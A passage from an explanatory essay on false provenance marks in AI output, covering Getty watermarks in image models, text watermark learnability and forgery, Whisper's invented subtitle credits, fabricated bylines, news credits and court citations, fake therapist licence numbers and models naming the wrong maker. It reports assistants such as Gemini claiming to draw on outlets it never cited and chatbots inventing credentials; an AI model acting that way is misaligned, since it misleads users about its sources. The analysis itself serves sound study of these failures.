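This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.075%, or about one image in 1,300. At any higher rate, the chance of finding at least one watermark in the experiment would have been above 95%.

But the images were not independent, because each prompt was used for four of them and a prompt that produces one watermark is likely to produce more. In the extreme case, some prompts always produce a watermark and the rest never do. The second, third and fourth images from each prompt then add no information, and the experiment amounts to 1,000 trials instead of 4,000.

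To cover the cases in between, let *f* be the share of prompts that can produce a watermark, and *r* the share of images from such a prompt that have one. The chance that four images from one of these prompts include at least one watermark is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴. The probability of finding none in the whole experiment is therefore

(1 − *f* · [1 − (1 − *r*)⁴])¹⁰⁰⁰

and the overall rate of watermarks is *f* · *r*. Setting the probability to 5% gives the following limits.

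| Share of images marked, for prompts that can produce a mark (*r*) | Upper limit on the overall rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| 10% | 0.087%, or 1 in 1,150 |
| 50% | 0.16%, or 1 in 630 |
| 100% | 0.30%, or 1 in 330 |

Some users reported watermarks on about half of their images, which suggests that the 50% row is realistic for some prompts. An article in evidence estimated that people were making 2 million images a day through Stability's official channels. At a rate of 0.16%, about 3,000 of those would have a watermark. Stability's test could therefore easily find no watermarks while the model was producing thousands of false ones a day. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in DiffusionDB.

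A second Stability experiment used 525 prompts from customers of Getty's own image generator, each sharing at least five words with a Getty caption. The roughly 2,100 images from each model again showed no watermarks, except possibly two very distorted ones in a corner of one image. Evidently, a prompt's resemblance to a Getty caption is not enough by itself to produce a watermark. But with so few prompts, the experiment sets an even looser limit on the overall watermark rate, which could be as high as 0.57% if some prompts always gave a watermark.

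Stability held much better data, in the form of more than 243 million images that users had made on DreamStudio, its own website for the model. Stability's lawyers said that transferring the images would take 472 hours and that storing them would be "incredibly expensive", and Getty did not press for them. A small random sample would have been enough. If 100,000 of the images had included no watermarks, the upper limit on the watermark rate would have been about one in 33,000. The sample would also have measured the field rate, meaning the rate in ordinary use. Both parties had instead measured elicited rates, which researchers get with prompts they choose themselves.

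The judge found that iStock logos from the version 1 models and Getty logos from the version 2 models infringed Getty's trade marks, but dismissed the trade mark claim over SD XL and version 1.6. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of Justice refused Stability permission to appeal the infringement findings but allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright claim. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the 2026 Court of Appeal hearing on that claim.

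### Stock video with a watermark on almost every clip

In Stable Diffusion's training data, the watermarks were concentrated in certain kinds of picture, but nearly every clip in the video dataset WebVid-10M has the same one. *Frozen in Time* (Bain et al., 2021) introduced the WebVid collection, which consists of short captioned clips from a stock-footage website. The clips were free previews with the name of the stock agency Shutterstock across the picture. WebVid-10M has more than 10 million of them, and it became a standard training set for early text-to-video models because few public alternatives were as large.

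Models trained on watermarked stock footage routinely produced watermarked video. The best-known example is ModelScope, a text-to-video model that Alibaba researchers released in 2023. Its clips often showed Shutterstock's name, sometimes clearly enough to read, even on scenes that no stock agency would have filmed.

The watermark appeared without trigger words in the prompt because nearly every training clip had it, whatever the subject. Video also makes a watermark easier to learn, because it stays in place while people and scenery move, making it one of the most predictable parts of the clip.

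ModelScope's developers started from Stable Diffusion, which did not put Shutterstock's name on everything it generated, and further training on marked clips was enough to change that. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, SDXL put a made-up logo on fewer than half of its images even when all 3,000 new training pictures had it. WebVid-10M had thousands of times as many examples, all with the same real logo, which probably explains much of the difference.

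Nobody seems to have published a careful count of how many ModelScope clips had the watermark, so the evidence that it was common is weaker than the number of examples online might suggest. There is some confirmation from other developers who kept using WebVid-10M. Some of them trained a small extra network to absorb the watermark, which would hardly have been worth the trouble if it had appeared only occasionally.

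### Why artists' signatures come out garbled

Unlike copies of a stock agency's logo, painters' signatures share only a general appearance. They are short lines of joined strokes, usually in a lower corner, in a colour that stands out from the surrounding paint.

Suppose a training set has 100,000 signed paintings by 20,000 painters. A signature appears in the corner 100,000 times, but each name appears only five times on average, far below the 200 to 3,000 repetitions at which Carlini found memorised pictures. The training set therefore gives the model plenty of evidence about where a signature goes and roughly what it looks like, but very little about how any particular one is spelled.

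Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, which turns signatures into scribbles. The model's early prediction for the corner of an image averages many possible signatures into a faint smear. As the noise clears, the model sharpens the smear into strokes that look like parts of letters, but it has not learned the names well enough to spell one.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion also rendered small lettering of any kind poorly. They worked on a compressed version of the picture, in which an image 512 pixels wide became a grid 64 cells wide. A signature 60 pixels long and 15 pixels high covered about eight cells by two, which left little room for letters. These models also garbled shop signs and book covers, so some of the garbling on Lensa's portraits may not have been specific to signatures.

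If this explanation is right, better models will produce more convincing false signatures. A model that matched its training data perfectly would draw complete, legible names, because real paintings have them. The names most likely to be reproduced are those of famous painters, whose signed works appear online in hundreds or thousands of copies. Naming a painter in the prompt raises the likelihood further, because most of the signed pictures the model associates with that name have the same signature, repeated almost as consistently as a logo.

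A Getty preview combines both kinds of mark. The company name is the same on every preview, and the photographer's name below it varies. By the same reasoning, a generated banner should often have a readable "Getty Images" above an unreadable name.

These predictions remain largely untested. The published evidence on signatures consists mostly of anecdotes like the Lensa portraits. Getty's evidence to the High Court of Justice included a Reddit post from about August 2024 in which someone asked how to remove a "blurry watermark in one of the corners". The judge gave it no weight, partly because it mentioned neither Getty nor iStock. Garbled signatures are likewise hard to count, because they don't identify anyone who might complain or keep records. A useful study, which no one appears to have done, would take a random sample of generated paintings and count how many have something like a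 signature, how many of those spell a name, and how many of the names belong to real artists.

### Hidden watermarks in text

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer places in a model's output so that software can later recognise the output as machine-made. The best-known design for text is the green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

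Before the model picks each token, the method combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random number, and uses that number to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, *γ*, on a green list. It then adds a constant, *δ*, to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of picking a green token by e<sup>δ</sup>. If *γ* is 0.25 and *δ* is 2, a 25% chance of picking a green token rises to 71%. When only one token makes sense, the model usually still picks it, so the text reads naturally. The green list changes with each new token, and a reader without the key sees no pattern.

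A detector with the key can rebuild every list and count the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

*z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected by chance. In a text of 200 tokens with *γ* at 0.25, about 50 green tokens are expected by chance. If the detector counts 90, *z* is 6.5, and the probability of a count that high by chance is less than one in ten billion.

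The calculation assumes that any writer without the key will use green tokens only as often as expected by chance. This is reasonable for people but can be false for a language model trained on watermarked text.

Suppose Alice runs a chatbot with a green-list watermark, and Bob trains his own model on the chatbot's answers. Bob has neither the key nor the watermarking software. But in Alice's answers, each token is followed unusually often by tokens on its green list, and the lists are the same in every answer. Bob's training loss rewards his model for predicting those answers, so the model begins to favour the same tokens. Like the agency's logo, the watermark is a regular pattern that goes with certain content, and the loss does not depend on whose pattern it is.

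*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Sander and colleagues, shows that watermarked text can leave a detectable trace in models trained on it, much as a radioactive tracer does in whatever absorbs it. The researchers fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on text from a watermarked model and then looked for the trace. In the most realistic settings, it was difficult to tell whether a model had trained on another model's output unless that output was watermarked, in which case the training could be detected with high confidence. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) presents the same experiments and reports that the test could detect training on watermarked instructions with a p-value below 0.00001 (the probability of so strong a result by chance) when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked.

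The strength of the trace depended on the share of watermarked text, the fine-tuning procedure and how robust the watermark was. The link with robustness makes sense for green lists. A list that depends on only the previous token tends to survive light editing, because changing a word disturbs only the lists next to it. It is also easier for another model to learn, because each token recurs many times in the training text with the same list after it. If the list depends on a longer run of tokens, most runs occur too rarely for Bob's model to learn what follows them.

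An ordinary detector would not necessarily attribute Bob's text to Alice, because the trace was weak and the researchers needed specialised methods to find it. They also note that their test may not be usable for detecting the use of Bob's model itself. Proving that a model has absorbed a watermark is much easier than misattributing a single document, because an investigator can collect as much of the model's output as necessary, while a document has a fixed length. The following figures are for *γ* = 0.25.

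| Green tokens in Bob's text | *z* for 200 tokens | *z* for 1,000 tokens | Tokens needed for a p-value of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.3 | 0.7 | about 34,000 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 3.7 | about 1,400 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 11.0 | about 150 |

If Bob's model uses green tokens 26% of the time, a detector couldn't pick up the watermark in a single essay, but it could in a book's worth of output. At 40%, a detector would attribute even a few paragraphs to Alice's chatbot with high confidence.

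A model can be trained to reach the higher rates. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu and colleagues trained student models to imitate a watermarked teacher. The students produced strongly watermarked text under normal sampling, with no special software. This worked for several kinds of watermark, though those that distort the text least took far more training examples to learn. Further training on ordinary text weakened the watermark.

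Gu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could damage a company's reputation by training a model on its chatbot's watermarked answers, then using that model to write offensive or dangerous text that the company's own detector would attribute to its chatbot. Doing this on purpose is forgery, but a developer could accidentally get a similar result by training heavily on a popular chatbot's answers because they cost less than human-written ones.

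In the accidental case, the hidden watermark is a fabricated signal in the same sense as the Getty logo on the temple garden image. It would appear in Bob's text regardless of the topic or who asked for it, and it points to a source that did not write the text. Both marks are still good evidence about training data. The user who posted the temple garden image correctly concluded from the grey stamps that Stable Diffusion had learned from Getty's pictures.

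The error rate of a statistical watermark detector is hard to measure in practice. Developers can test the detector on human writing and find almost no false positives, but that result does not cover text from models trained on watermarked output. It is unknown how many such models are in use and how strongly their text carries another developer's watermark.

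## Bylines, credits, official seals and claims of identity

False credits are easier to identify in speech recognition than in image generation. When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so any credit line in it is false. Showing that an agency's logo on a generated picture is false requires establishing that the agency did not take the picture.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Whisper, a speech recognition model OpenAI released in 2022. They gave its large-v3 version 301,317 audio files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a public collection of labelled sounds, while 38,738 came from three smaller collections and 9,301 were silence or artificial noise. The researchers used the labels to remove anything that might include a human voice, and left out music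 because the labels did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. They set the language to English and the temperature to zero, and ignored output that was only punctuation.

Whisper produced text for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3%. It wrote 41,231 different texts, but the 1,270 that occurred more than once made up 67% of all outputs. The last column below shows the published shares multiplied by 40.3%.

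| Whisper's output | Share of invented transcripts | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.76% | 10.0% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.32% | 4.2% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.58% | 1.0% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| "subtitles by steamteamextra" | 0.03% | 0.01% |

"Thanks for watching" implies a video that does not exist, but it names nobody. The Amara line is a full provenance signal because it credits the volunteers who subtitle videos on the website Amara.org. Whisper output this credit for about 560 recordings that contained no words. The 30 most common outputs also included "transcript emily beynon", which credits an individual.

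The sound had little influence on the phrase. Barański and colleagues took 200 of the files and cut or repeated them to set lengths. When a recut file produced text, it was the same text as before in at most 31% of cases. The length mattered more. Whisper produced text for 52% of the one-second files, 12% of the ten-second files and 62% of the 30-second files. Some outputs did depend on the recording, since animal noises often produced words such as "woof".

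*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports much higher rates for the same version of Whisper. The model wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of quiet background noise, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as text, all three rates are 100%. The two studies used different clips and settings, and clip length alone can change the rate fivefold.

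These rates come from tests meant to elicit false text, which is much rarer when people are talking. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues that used more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, which were more common when speakers paused for longer.

Even so, false credits turn up in transcripts of realistic recordings. In *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024) tested Whisper on mock clinical interviews in preparation for a study on suicide prevention. Four of the 16 transcripts had an invented sentence. One of the four transcripts ended with the German for "Subtitles by" and the name of a real person, which the researchers withheld.

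### Why silence produces a subtitle credit

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Dolev et al. and Barański et al. both attribute the false credits to video subtitles in that data. Subtitle files often include lines that nobody speaks. For example, a subtitler may add a credit during a video's closing music, where it won't cover any dialogue.

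During training, the software cut the audio into 30-second windows and paired each one with its transcript. The text to predict for a window of closing music could therefore be "Subtitles by the Amara.org community". Training rewards the model for predicting that line from that kind of sound, just as it rewards an image generator for drawing an agency's logo on a news photo. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which unchecked training data pair silence, noise or music with arbitrary text.

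*Swedish Whispers* (2025) mentions another hypothesis, that Whisper saw too few silent examples with an empty transcript. OpenAI's paper on Whisper says that training included only a sample of the windows without speech. The two explanations can combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 windows contain only music, of which 90,000 have no subtitle and 10,000 have a credit or sign-off. If the developers keep one in ten of the windows without subtitles, 9,000 remain alongside the 10,000 with text. The share with text rises from 10% to 53%, so a model that always picks the most likely option will now write something.

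Whisper's standard software checks for silence, but stock phrases can pass the check. By default, the software discards a window of audio when the model assigns a low probability to speech, unless the model also assigns a fairly high probability to the words it produced. A phrase that appeared thousands of times in training easily qualifies for that exception.

The same types of phrase appear in other languages, as expected if subtitles are the cause. Zolkepli merged public lists of phrases that Whisper fabricated into a collection of 40,891 entries in 100 languages. It includes the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". Most entries are not stock phrases, however, since about nine in ten of those he considered for further use had been observed only once.

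### How well a phrase filter works

Whisper repeats certain phrases so often that Barański and colleagues could build a filter from them. They listed outputs that occurred more than four times and that a separate statistical model of English rated as unlikely. The second condition kept everyday phrases such as "thank you" off the list. The filter removes immediate repetitions from a transcript and then deletes any phrase on the list.

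They tested the filter on speech recordings with added sounds. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the model adds enough words. SileroVAD, the detector in the table, finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, so that Whisper receives only those.

| Method | Sounds only before or after the speech | Sounds also overlapping the speech |
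|---|---|---|
| No processing | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Phrase filter | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Speech detector | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Both | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The filter helps, but much of the improvement probably comes from deleting repetitions. These made up about 70% of the hallucinations found in the unprocessed transcripts, and a single one can add many words. Barański and colleagues report that no detectable hallucinations remained after filtering, but this result was guaranteed because their detector looked for the same repetitions and phrases that the filter deletes.

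A phrase list misses any text that Whisper invents only once, and such texts made up a third of the total. It also deletes phrases that people really said. Zolkepli found that 54% of large-v3's outputs on voice-free clips exactly matched a phrase in his collection, but so did roughly a fifth of outputs on clips with speech. A match is therefore much better evidence of a false credit when the recording is already known to contain no speech. Later fixes change the model itself, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% in non-speech hallucinations.

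### Bylines on articles nobody wrote

Researchers built a model that generated bylines on purpose in 2019. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, wanted to study machine-written propaganda before others used it, and made a news generator called Grover. They treated an article as five fields and trained the model on their joint distribution:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

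Given some of an article's fields, such as the domain (the news outlet's web address), Grover could fill in the others. A user could enter an outlet, a date and a headline, have the model write the article, and then have it add an author. Human raters gave propaganda rewritten by Grover a trustworthiness score of 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for the human-written originals.

Grover's design makes it easy to see what a generated byline depends on. The model draws the name from

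p(authors | domain, date, headline, body)

and so picks somebody who would plausibly have written such an article for such an outlet. Nothing in the formula represents who actually wrote the text.

Chatbots have no separate field for the author, but they learn the same association from ordinary text. In 2023, someone contacted a Guardian journalist about an article that the journalist couldn't remember writing. InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"* reports that the journalist had covered the subject before, but the newspaper could find no trace of the article. ChatGPT had invented it for a user who asked about articles on that subject. Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, said the article "seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it", as quoted in MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication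 Forms AI Working Group*. The false byline was convincing because the journalist did cover that subject, and a model that has learned who covers a subject will put a fitting name on an article it invents.

A summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times had the same fault. It recommended *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee and *Hurricane Season* by Brit Bennett. Lee and Bennett are real novelists, but The Mill reports that the freelance journalist who compiled the list had relied on a chatbot, which invented the books.

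Sometimes the outlet is fictional as well. In J-Source's *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, a journalism professor in Québec describes how Google's Gemini generated a report of a strike by school bus drivers and credited it to "fake-example.ca". There was no strike, and a technical fault had taken the buses off the road. The address looks like the placeholders that programmers put in sample documents. It has the form of a source, but an attentive reader could have spotted that it was fake.

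### How AI assistants credit news outlets

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, measured several rates, which individual cases cannot provide. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

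The journalists found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers. These problems included missing sources and real sources that did not support the claim, as well as false attributions, so the figure is not a rate of fabrication.

In a more relevant count, the study's journalists recorded answers that credited information to an outlet, in words such as "according to CBC News", when the credit was wrong or impossible to verify. They found this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Each assistant gave about a quarter of the answers, so the overall rate was between 13% and 16%. Some of these credits may have been correct but impossible to verify because the answer gave no link.

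The broadcasters began each question with an instruction to use their own work, such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". Gemini answered CBC's question about the Los Angeles fires with a list of causes "according to CBC News" and five links, none of them to CBC. In its answer to the American broadcaster NPR, it wrote that it was "drawing from NPR sources" and listed 11 sources, none from NPR. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have followed the instruction only in its wording.

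This amounts to a natural version of Lewis's test, because the name in the credit changed with the broadcaster who asked, while the sources behind the answer could stay the same. The broadcasters had requested genuine sources, so the false credits were the model's own addition. But Gemini would presumably have named these outlets much less often without the instruction, so the 54% does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

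The study also found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT invented links that looked right but didn't work, some of them to pages on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted an article on a controversial subject. The EBU and BBC do not report how often the assistants invented links.

A newer test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), put 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reporting to six more recent chatbots, but mainly measured the accuracy of the answers. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) looked for missing credits by testing models with web search on 140 Canadian news articles. The answers linked to a Canadian site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When asked for the outlet's name, the models gave one in 74%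 to 97% of cases.

Together, those last figures and the EBU and BBC's results point to a practical difficulty. Asking an assistant for its sources makes it name more of them, but the extra names are useful only if they come from what the search tool retrieved. As of July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 study to show the scale of the sourcing problem. Developers have since replaced the models the study tested, so its rates describe the assistants of mid-2025.

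### Licence notices and producers' tags

Programmers often start a source file with a notice that names the copyright owner and the terms on which others may use the code. The wording of a common licence is identical in every file, while the owner and the year vary. A code model is therefore likely to reproduce the licence perfectly but have to guess the owner and the year.

GitHub engineer Albert Ziegler searched about 450,000 suggestions from a 2021 internal trial of Copilot, the company's programming assistant, for passages that matched its training data. He reported 41 cases of interest, mostly standard material that many programmers reuse. In one, Copilot suggested opening an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data.

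Copilot copied the wording of that licence but fabricated the claim that it applied to the file. An empty file has no terms of use until its author chooses some, and Copilot would have had the same reason to suggest the licence to any author. The programmer could decline the suggestion. The risk is greater when software agents write whole files that nobody reads closely, because this licence requires anyone who distributes the program to share its source code on the same terms.

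Better measurements exist for the reverse problem, in which the content has a real origin but the model gives a false account of it. *LiCoEval* (Xu et al., 2024) tested 14 language models and found that even the best of them produced code strikingly similar to existing open-source code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most of the models failed to give accurate licence information for that code. A wrong licence on copied code is like the wrong authors GPT-4.1 gave for the real survey paper.

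In popular music, the equivalent of a watermark is the producer's tag, a short spoken or sung phrase that identifies who made the track. Like an agency's logo, a tag should be easy for a model to learn, because a producer may use the same recording of it on dozens of otherwise different songs. In 2024, record companies suing the music generator Suno alleged that some of its output contained recognisable tags. Suno acknowledged in its reply that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings. The examples in the complaint were selected to support a copyright claim, much as Getty's were, and don't show how often a tag appears when the user hasn't tried to obtain one.

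### Seals, court papers and professional licences

A false official seal in a generated image can come from the user or the model. A user who asks for a diploma with a particular university's seal has chosen the false mark, and the result is a forgery. But if the user asks for a blank certificate and the image includes a government emblem, the model added it. Evidence about seals, certification marks and letterheads is thin and mostly anecdotal. People post single images, often without the prompt needed to tell whether the user asked for the mark.

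Common marks will probably be more legible than rare ones. Safety marks appear in the same form in millions of product photographs, so a generator could draw one correctly on a product that no laboratory has tested. A small town's seal would more likely come out as a circle of false lettering, like the signatures on Lensa's portraits.

A better-documented example of a false official document comes from text. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm after they relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge demanded copies, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT for the text, and the other filed what it produced. One invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a docket number and a panel of three appeal judges. The docket number belonged to a different case, and although the judges were real, one of them sat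 on another appeals court. The lawyer who used ChatGPT had asked for a decision he believed existed, and the model added the judges and the docket number.

Claims to a professional licence can also combine a person's choice with a model's invention. In April 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that "therapist" chatbots on Instagram said they were licensed and gave licence numbers when its reporter asked about their credentials. Other users had created these characters with Meta's tools and chosen the role of therapist, but the model generated the licence numbers. Because the reporter asked for credentials in a handful of conversations, the results don't show how often chatbots give licence numbers unprompted.

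An invented licence number may also belong to a real therapist. Suppose a state gives its therapists five-digit numbers and has issued 30,000 of the 100,000 possible ones. A random guess then has a 30% chance of matching one of them. A patient who looked up a matching number would find a valid licence, and would have to compare the names to discover that it belonged to someone else.

### Models that give another model's name

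A chatbot's statement about who made it is also a sign of origin, and some chatbots name the wrong company. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collect several examples in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. A Chinese-language reply from Google's Gemini-Pro identified the model as Wenxin, which is made by the Chinese company Baidu. A reply from Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to name OpenAI as Spark's developer, and it directed a user to OpenAI's website for developers.

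Li and colleagues then tested 27 models with a set of 77 questions and found identity errors in seven, or 26%. This is a share of models, not of answers. The researchers stopped questioning a model as soon as it made a mistake, so one slip was enough. If a model gives a wrong identity in 1% of its answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one slip in 77 is

1 − 0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 54%

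The seven models may therefore have been wrong only rarely. Some of the errors were about a model's abilities or general description, not another company's name.

In later studies, how often models misidentify themselves depends on the model and on how hard the researchers push. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials. Two of the other six were refusals. *STEMMA* (2026) used a group of AI agents to talk models out of their identity over whole conversations. By the paper's stricter measure, the agents succeeded 0 to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When they succeeded, models from Alibaba's Qwen family and ByteDance's Seed family mostly named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The *STEMMA* rates come from deliberate attacks, and a user who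 simply asks a chatbot what it is should expect far fewer errors.

One popular explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If those answers include sentences such as "I am ChatGPT", training rewards the new model for repeating them. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) builds on this idea by using identity slips under attack to measure how far a model has been distilled. *STEMMA* also interprets its results as pointing towards distillation, but calls them exploratory.

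Li and colleagues, by contrast, inferred that the errors were hallucinations and that the models were not copies of one another. They compared the models' writing, including how often each one used different parts of speech, and found that models with identity errors still wrote in distinct ways. This is good evidence against the possibility that a company has relabeled somebody else's model, but much weaker evidence against distillation. A developer could train a model mostly on its own data and add a modest number of ChatGPT's answers, which might be enough to pass on the name without making the two models write alike.

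A model's false claim of identity could also come from ordinary web data rather than distillation. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online, and a developer who trains on web pages will collect some of them without using a competitor's product. iFlytek gave this kind of explanation for Spark, saying it had used common public datasets that included links to OpenAI. Web data would also explain Gemini-Pro's mistake if Chinese web pages about chatbots mention Baidu's model more often than Google's.

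Both explanations predict the same slips, so a slip is only weak evidence for either one. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and that 30% of models trained only on web pages do so too. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which would raise a 50% probability of distillation to only 67%. Getting real figures would require training the same model with and without a competitor's answers and counting the slips in each version. A company that puts a statistical watermark in its chatbot's answers can test for distillation more directly, by checking a rival model for traces of the watermark.

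The absence of slips proves equally little, since a developer can train a model to give the right name. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same introduction, naming iFlytek as its developer. That answer is a genuine mark by Lewis's test, because another company would have trained the model to give another name, but it doesn't show where the training data came from.

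## Invented references and how often the model saw the real ones

References are the easiest marks of origin to study in detail. A reference has fields such as authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages, and anyone can check each one against a catalogue. A generated reference can therefore be partly right, and the correct fields hint at what the model learned. A paper's citation count is also a rough measure of how often its reference appeared in the training data, because a paper with thousands of citations appears in thousands of reference lists. Niimi used citation counts this way in the study that opens with the false marketing reference.

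### A hundred references from GPT-4.1

Niimi picked 20 topics in computer science, such as diffusion models, and asked GPT-4.1 for five "recent academic papers" on each. The model had no search tool. The prompt included a template with a slot for each field, told the model to add no explanation, and let it leave a field blank if unsure. Checks against Google Scholar gave the following result:

- 15 references were completely correct.
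- 68 matched a real paper but had at least one detail wrong (corrupted references).
- 17 matched no known paper (invented references).

For 81 of the 83 references to real papers, Niimi also measured how close the generated version came to the true one. Software converted each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the two lists, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The best-fitting line was

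similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

so a paper with ten times as many citations scored about 0.2 higher. The correlation was 0.75, which means that the logarithm of the citation count accounted for 56% of the variation in similarity. The scatter around the line also shrank as citations rose.

Niimi reports two thresholds. The first, near 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the same data, and Niimi places the start of a shift from guesswork to recall there. The second, about 1,200 citations, is where near-verbatim recall is supposed to begin. It comes from a cluster of almost perfect references, in which the least-cited paper had 1,248 citations.

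The upper threshold is less certain than it sounds. Niimi prints four errors next to the real records, and all four are in references to papers with more than 2,600 citations. The similarity score can also be high when much of a reference is wrong. One reference scored 0.798 although its co-authors, journal, volume and pages were false.

Another of Niimi's comparisons exaggerates the effect of citation counts. On a scale from 0 (invented) to 2 (correct), references above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245, and the rest averaged 0.725. But a paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so all 17 invented references fall into the lower group. The published averages imply that the lower group would have averaged about 1.09 without them, and that only 12 of the 49 references in the upper group were completely correct. The correlation among real papers is better evidence that exposure matters.

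### Which fields the model learns first

For the 68 corrupted references, Niimi marked seven fields as right or wrong and compared the results with the logarithm of the citation count.

| Field | Correlation with citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves from fairly low counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves from fairly low counts |
| Co-authors | 0.57 | Nearly always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
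| Journal | 0.37 | Nearly always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Pages | 0.31 | Unreliable even for famous papers |
| Volume | 0.25 | Unreliable even for famous papers |
| Year | 0.04 | No relation to citations |

Niimi's explanation is that models see some fields more often than others. People mention a paper's title and first author in lectures, blog posts and ordinary prose, but they rarely give its volume and page numbers outside a reference list. Earlier studies summarised in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* also found that the title is the most accurate field and that volume and page numbers are often wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), the author list was the least accurate field, which is compatible with Niimi's order because a list can have the correct first author but contain errors in later names.

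Titles come out ahead partly because Niimi matches references by title, so most references with a badly wrong title count as invented and are left out of this comparison.

The result for the year is odd, since a famous paper's date appears nearly as often as its first author. Niimi suggests that the model estimates when a topic was most active and picks a year from that period. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for recent papers and used 2023 as the sample year in its template. All four of the errors printed beside the real record are dated 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The prompt that produced the marketing reference also asked for recent papers but, as Niimi quotes it, gave no sample year, and that reference is dated 2010. These cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but repeating the experiment with a different year in the template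 would settle it.

A wrong year can also lead to a wrong volume. GPT-4.1 placed one 2020 paper in volume 66 of *Communications of the ACM*, dated 2023. The real volume was 63, but the journal publishes one volume a year, so 66 is the right number for 2023. Another reference, also dated 2023, gives the NeurIPS conference proceedings volume for that year. The model seems to have learned how volumes correspond to years and applied this to a false date, so checking only that the volume and year agree would not reveal the error.

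### When separate papers run together

The reference with volume 66 is also Niimi's only clear example of the model blending famous papers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator, in the 2014 paper "Generative adversarial nets". In 2020 they published "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM*. GPT-4.1 combined the title of the first with the journal of the second and added the subtitle "A Review and New Perspectives", which is from neither paper. Niimi notes that several surveys of the subject have similar wording. The 2020 paper had 19,612 citations, so lack of exposure is unlikely to have caused the error.

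The false marketing reference is a looser composite. The table compares each of its fields with the nearest real source that Niimi identifies.

| Field | Invented reference | Nearest real source |
|---|---|---|
| First two authors | Chitturi, P., and Raghunathan, B. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote a 2007 paper on emotions and product preferences with Vijay Mahajan |
| Other authors | Sciandra, R., and Sikora, J. | None identified |
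| Year | 2010 | None identified |
| Start of title | "RFM and CLV: Using" | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee |
| Rest of title | "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | None identified |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal, which published a 2013 article by Richard Webber on the history of the field |
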